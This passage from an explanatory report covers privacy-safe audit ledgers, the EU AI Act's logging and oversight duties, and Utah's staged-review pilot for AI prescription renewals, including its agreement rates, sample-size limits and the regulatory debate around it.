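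One solution is to keep the complaint in a separate database and put only its hash in the ledger. The shop can then delete the complaint, and the chain still passes its checks. Kühlewind and Birkholz ask that future standards allow this. But a hash alone may not hide a short piece of data. If an entry contains only the hash of a customer's name, someone with the customer list could hash every name and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the data.

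Sato requires cryptographic erasure, in which the software encrypts personal data and later destroys the key. Destroying the key also makes copies in old backups unreadable, unless someone kept a copy of the key or the original text.

After either kind of deletion, an outsider can still recompute the trust level, because the decision, task type, versions and rule remain, but can no longer check whether the refund was right. Where the law allows, the shop should finish its audits before it deletes the evidence. Even a ledger of hashes leaks some information, because each entry in a shared log shows when something happened.

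Data that the shop never stores is easier to protect. *Soei* reports text that looked like passwords or other credentials in 1,326 raw log records, from 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had repeated some of it in their own messages and commands. *Soei* filters records before saving them, and its ledger contained no such text. It also stores no messages or file contents. That rule would be too strict for the shop, because an auditor needs to know what the reviewer saw.

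### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it includes these duties:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 14:** developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
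- **Article 19:** developers must keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period. This is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26:** organisations that use the system must keep the logs under their control for at least as long, with the same exception. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

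These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help developers comply were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

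The shop's refund system would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranked its job applicants would. The shop might also need more than six months of logs to explain why it promoted a system. If it promoted a system in January based on decisions from the previous autumn, then deleted the records of those decisions in June, nobody could recompute the trust level in July. The shop should keep the records behind a promotion for as long as the promotion lasts, and remove customers' details from them when it no longer needs those details.

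These articles of the Act don't require organisations to grant autonomy in stages, and they set no approval rate at which review may stop. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Its most specific review rule covers software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however good the system's record. An employer could use approval rates to help decide how closely to check its applicant-ranking system, but even if the system gained more autonomy, a trained person would have to be able to overrule it.

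## What has Utah's prescription renewal pilot shown?

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic could help renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind that any US state has approved. It is also a rare public trial of graduated autonomy, because physicians are meant to check less of the system's work as its record grows. In October, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

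### The rules for reducing review

To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label or pill bottle. At launch she also paid $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a shared record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it covers only about 190 drugs.

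The review rules are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which still has "draft" in its heading although the parties signed it in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
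| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One resembles the lower trust level in the shop, and Phase Three resembles the higher one with an audit sample. In Phase Two, which falls between them, physicians still review every renewal, but they do so afterward, so a patient may have taken the drug for days before anyone spots a mistake. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of Phase Two. It reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000 if each patient renewed one prescription.

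Sources also disagree about Phase One. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets a single total of 250 patients. The state has since changed the rule, and each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

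The new rule requires more evidence overall, but it counts prescriptions rather than patients. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. The 250 prescriptions in a group could therefore come from far fewer than 250 patients, and renewals for the same patient are not independent evidence.

Reaching the count isn't enough to reduce review, because the Office must also approve the move to Phase Two. The agreement names three benchmarks for Phase One: the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions physicians agree with, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without technical problems. It sets no required value for any of them. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that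 Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but it didn't give a number either. An outsider with every record from the pilot could therefore confirm that the count had reached 250, but couldn't determine whether the system had qualified for Phase Two.

The agreement also doesn't specify what would return the system to the previous phase. The Office can impose new safeguards or end the pilot at any time, so it could order full review again, but no error rate or incident triggers this automatically. Regular updates to the system are expected under the agreement, but the count doesn't have to restart after one.

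### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's report on them describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician didn't agree, he or she asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

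The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Origo gives laboratory tests as an example of what might be missing in such cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the other 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
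| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

A disagreement therefore doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. In about two-thirds of the renewals that the first physician questioned, the second physician agreed with the AI. Unlike a wrongly approved renewal, an unnecessary referral doesn't give the patient an unsuitable drug, but it takes up her time and can harm her if she runs out of medicine while she waits.

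The 97% figure is inflated because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physicians questioned nine, and the second physicians approved six of those. If equally strict second physicians had also reviewed the other 91, they would probably have questioned about six, and both physicians would have approved only about 85 of the 100.

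Without the number of cases, it is also hard to know how precise the 91% is. The 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 96% if physicians had agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, and about 87% to 94% if they had agreed with 228 of 250.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its system and a physician, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

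This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it doesn't show how safe the AI is on its own, because physicians authorised every prescription and could stop the bad ones. The Office also relied on reported incidents, and a patient who felt dizzy on a dose that no longer suited her might not have connected the problem with the renewal.

### What the physicians could see

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the next phase. That doesn't show they were lenient, and they did question one recommendation in eleven. But the results don't show how often they would catch an unsafe renewal, because nobody reports planting any to test them. Both the first and second physicians wanted more information in about 3% of recommended renewals. If the first physicians missed half of such cases, another 3% would be among the renewals they approved.

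The physicians also judged the recommendations on the information that the AI had gathered. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) listed what Surescripts may lack compared with a full medical record, including recent blood tests, blood pressure, allergic reactions and new diagnoses. For example, a patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. If she doesn't mention the diagnosis, the AI may recommend a renewal and the physician may agree, which would count as a success in the agreement rate.

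The Office replies that many ordinary renewals are based on no more information than this. Physicians often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last amount dispensed. These comparisons are fair, but the Office itself notes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her history. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that a pharmacist can also measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, while Doctronic's system can't. The Office also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

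The memorandum discussed requiring access to medical records. That would have shut out many people who have no regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who refuse both for a reason. This protects access to the service, but the physicians' agreement is hard to interpret in cases where the patient declined. To find out how often the records would have changed a decision, the state could obtain them for a random sample of consenting patients and have an independent physician review those cases again.

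### Why 91% and 99.2% measure different things

Before the pilot, Doctronic gave the state a much higher figure. In a study that both of the company's founders helped write, covering 500 urgent-care telehealth appointments, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The main diagnosis matched in only 81%, so in at least 18% of cases the two agreed on the treatment but not the diagnosis. This can happen because the same advice, such as to rest and take a painkiller, can suit several short illnesses.

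Unlike urgent care, a renewal requires the physician to decide whether a patient should keep taking a particular drug for up to three more months, given everything that may have changed since she started it. Agreement about how to treat a sore throat is little evidence of good judgment about that. Physicians in the pilot could also object that the AI had not found out enough, even if renewal later turned out to be right. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the system got worse, but it does show that the urgent-care result would have been misleading as a record for renewals.

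### What 250 prescriptions can show

Even 250 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 1.2%, and physicians questioned about 9% of the recommendations in Utah's pilot. Rare dangers are a bigger problem. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 include no such case.

Under the original rule, 250 patients renewing one drug each would have averaged just over one case per drug. Separate groups help but can be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts more than 30 drugs in one cardiovascular class. If the state's groups match those classes, reviews of common cholesterol drugs could have allowed the system to renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, without prior review. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about such drugs, and the state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with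 butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

The memorandum proposes other limits that don't depend on the system's record. For instance, before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the software would ask about bleeding and other warning signs, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. These checks protect against a rare bleed better than relying on the agreement rate to reveal one.

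Phase Three has a similar weakness. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were unsafe, a random check of 5% would miss all five in about 77% of months. The agreement would allow physicians to check high-risk drugs more often within that sample, but it doesn't require them to.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to referrals that physicians considered too cautious. If this worked perfectly, the system would approve another 87 of every 1,000 requests. But with a looser standard, it might also approve some of the 193 that physicians wanted to see. The state couldn't detect this from reviews collected before the change, so it should require new ones before counting the system's record towards Phase Two.

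### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice side effects or find that a drug no longer works, and that without this check patients could stay on poor treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, which answers the board's objection only for Phase One, not for the later phases.

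In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that researchers should also test whether the AI misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse than others. It warned of automation bias among the reviewing physicians and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the state reduces their role. These requests seem right for a system that would renew prescriptions for thousands of people, though the College represents physicians, whose work the system could replace.

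Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that he has serious concerns about asking an AI, rather than a clinician, to work out whether a drug caused a symptom the patient mentions, such as a headache or rash. But Oskowitz told Politico that the AI makes more checks than a typical appointment and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The published results don't support a claim that strong, because they don't compare patients' health under AI renewal and clinician renewal.

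*Doc in a Box* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, is more favourable. It calls the first results "very reasonable" and reproduces the state's comment that overcaution is welcome in a new system. The state also reasonably argues that doing nothing causes harm. Its memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of this problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but nobody has yet shown that the pilot reduces it.

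In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, objected that little evidence preceded the launch and that there was no plan for independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's findings. The state has since published some results and begun an independent review, but the review's outcome does not appear to be public yet.

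The commentary also questioned who would pay for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the limit. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled how responsible such a company is. A firm that pays for harmful renewals has more reason to keep physicians involved until the system is ready. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so federal regulators may leave these questions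 to Utah for now.

### Newer pilots and Doctronic's future

Utah has since approved other medical pilots with staged review. Legion Health and August AI also have agreements to renew existing prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed prescribers will at first check August AI's refills before patients receive them, then switch to checking them afterwards. In another pilot, Expect Fitness uses AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review in the first phase.

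Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI can start patients on a drug. It covers eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% each month. The first stage is shorter than Doctronic's but easier to justify, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

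The state also seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The Office now says a clinical AI tool must ordinarily reach a numerical agreement rate before review is reduced, and won't advance if it misses a benchmark. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report their findings.

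Other states could run similar pilots. Arizona and Texas have programmes for testing AI under relaxed rules, and Wyoming was preparing one when the Utah pilot began. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri. Doctronic's first term in Utah ran until October 2026. The Office can extend it, but no decision appears to be public.
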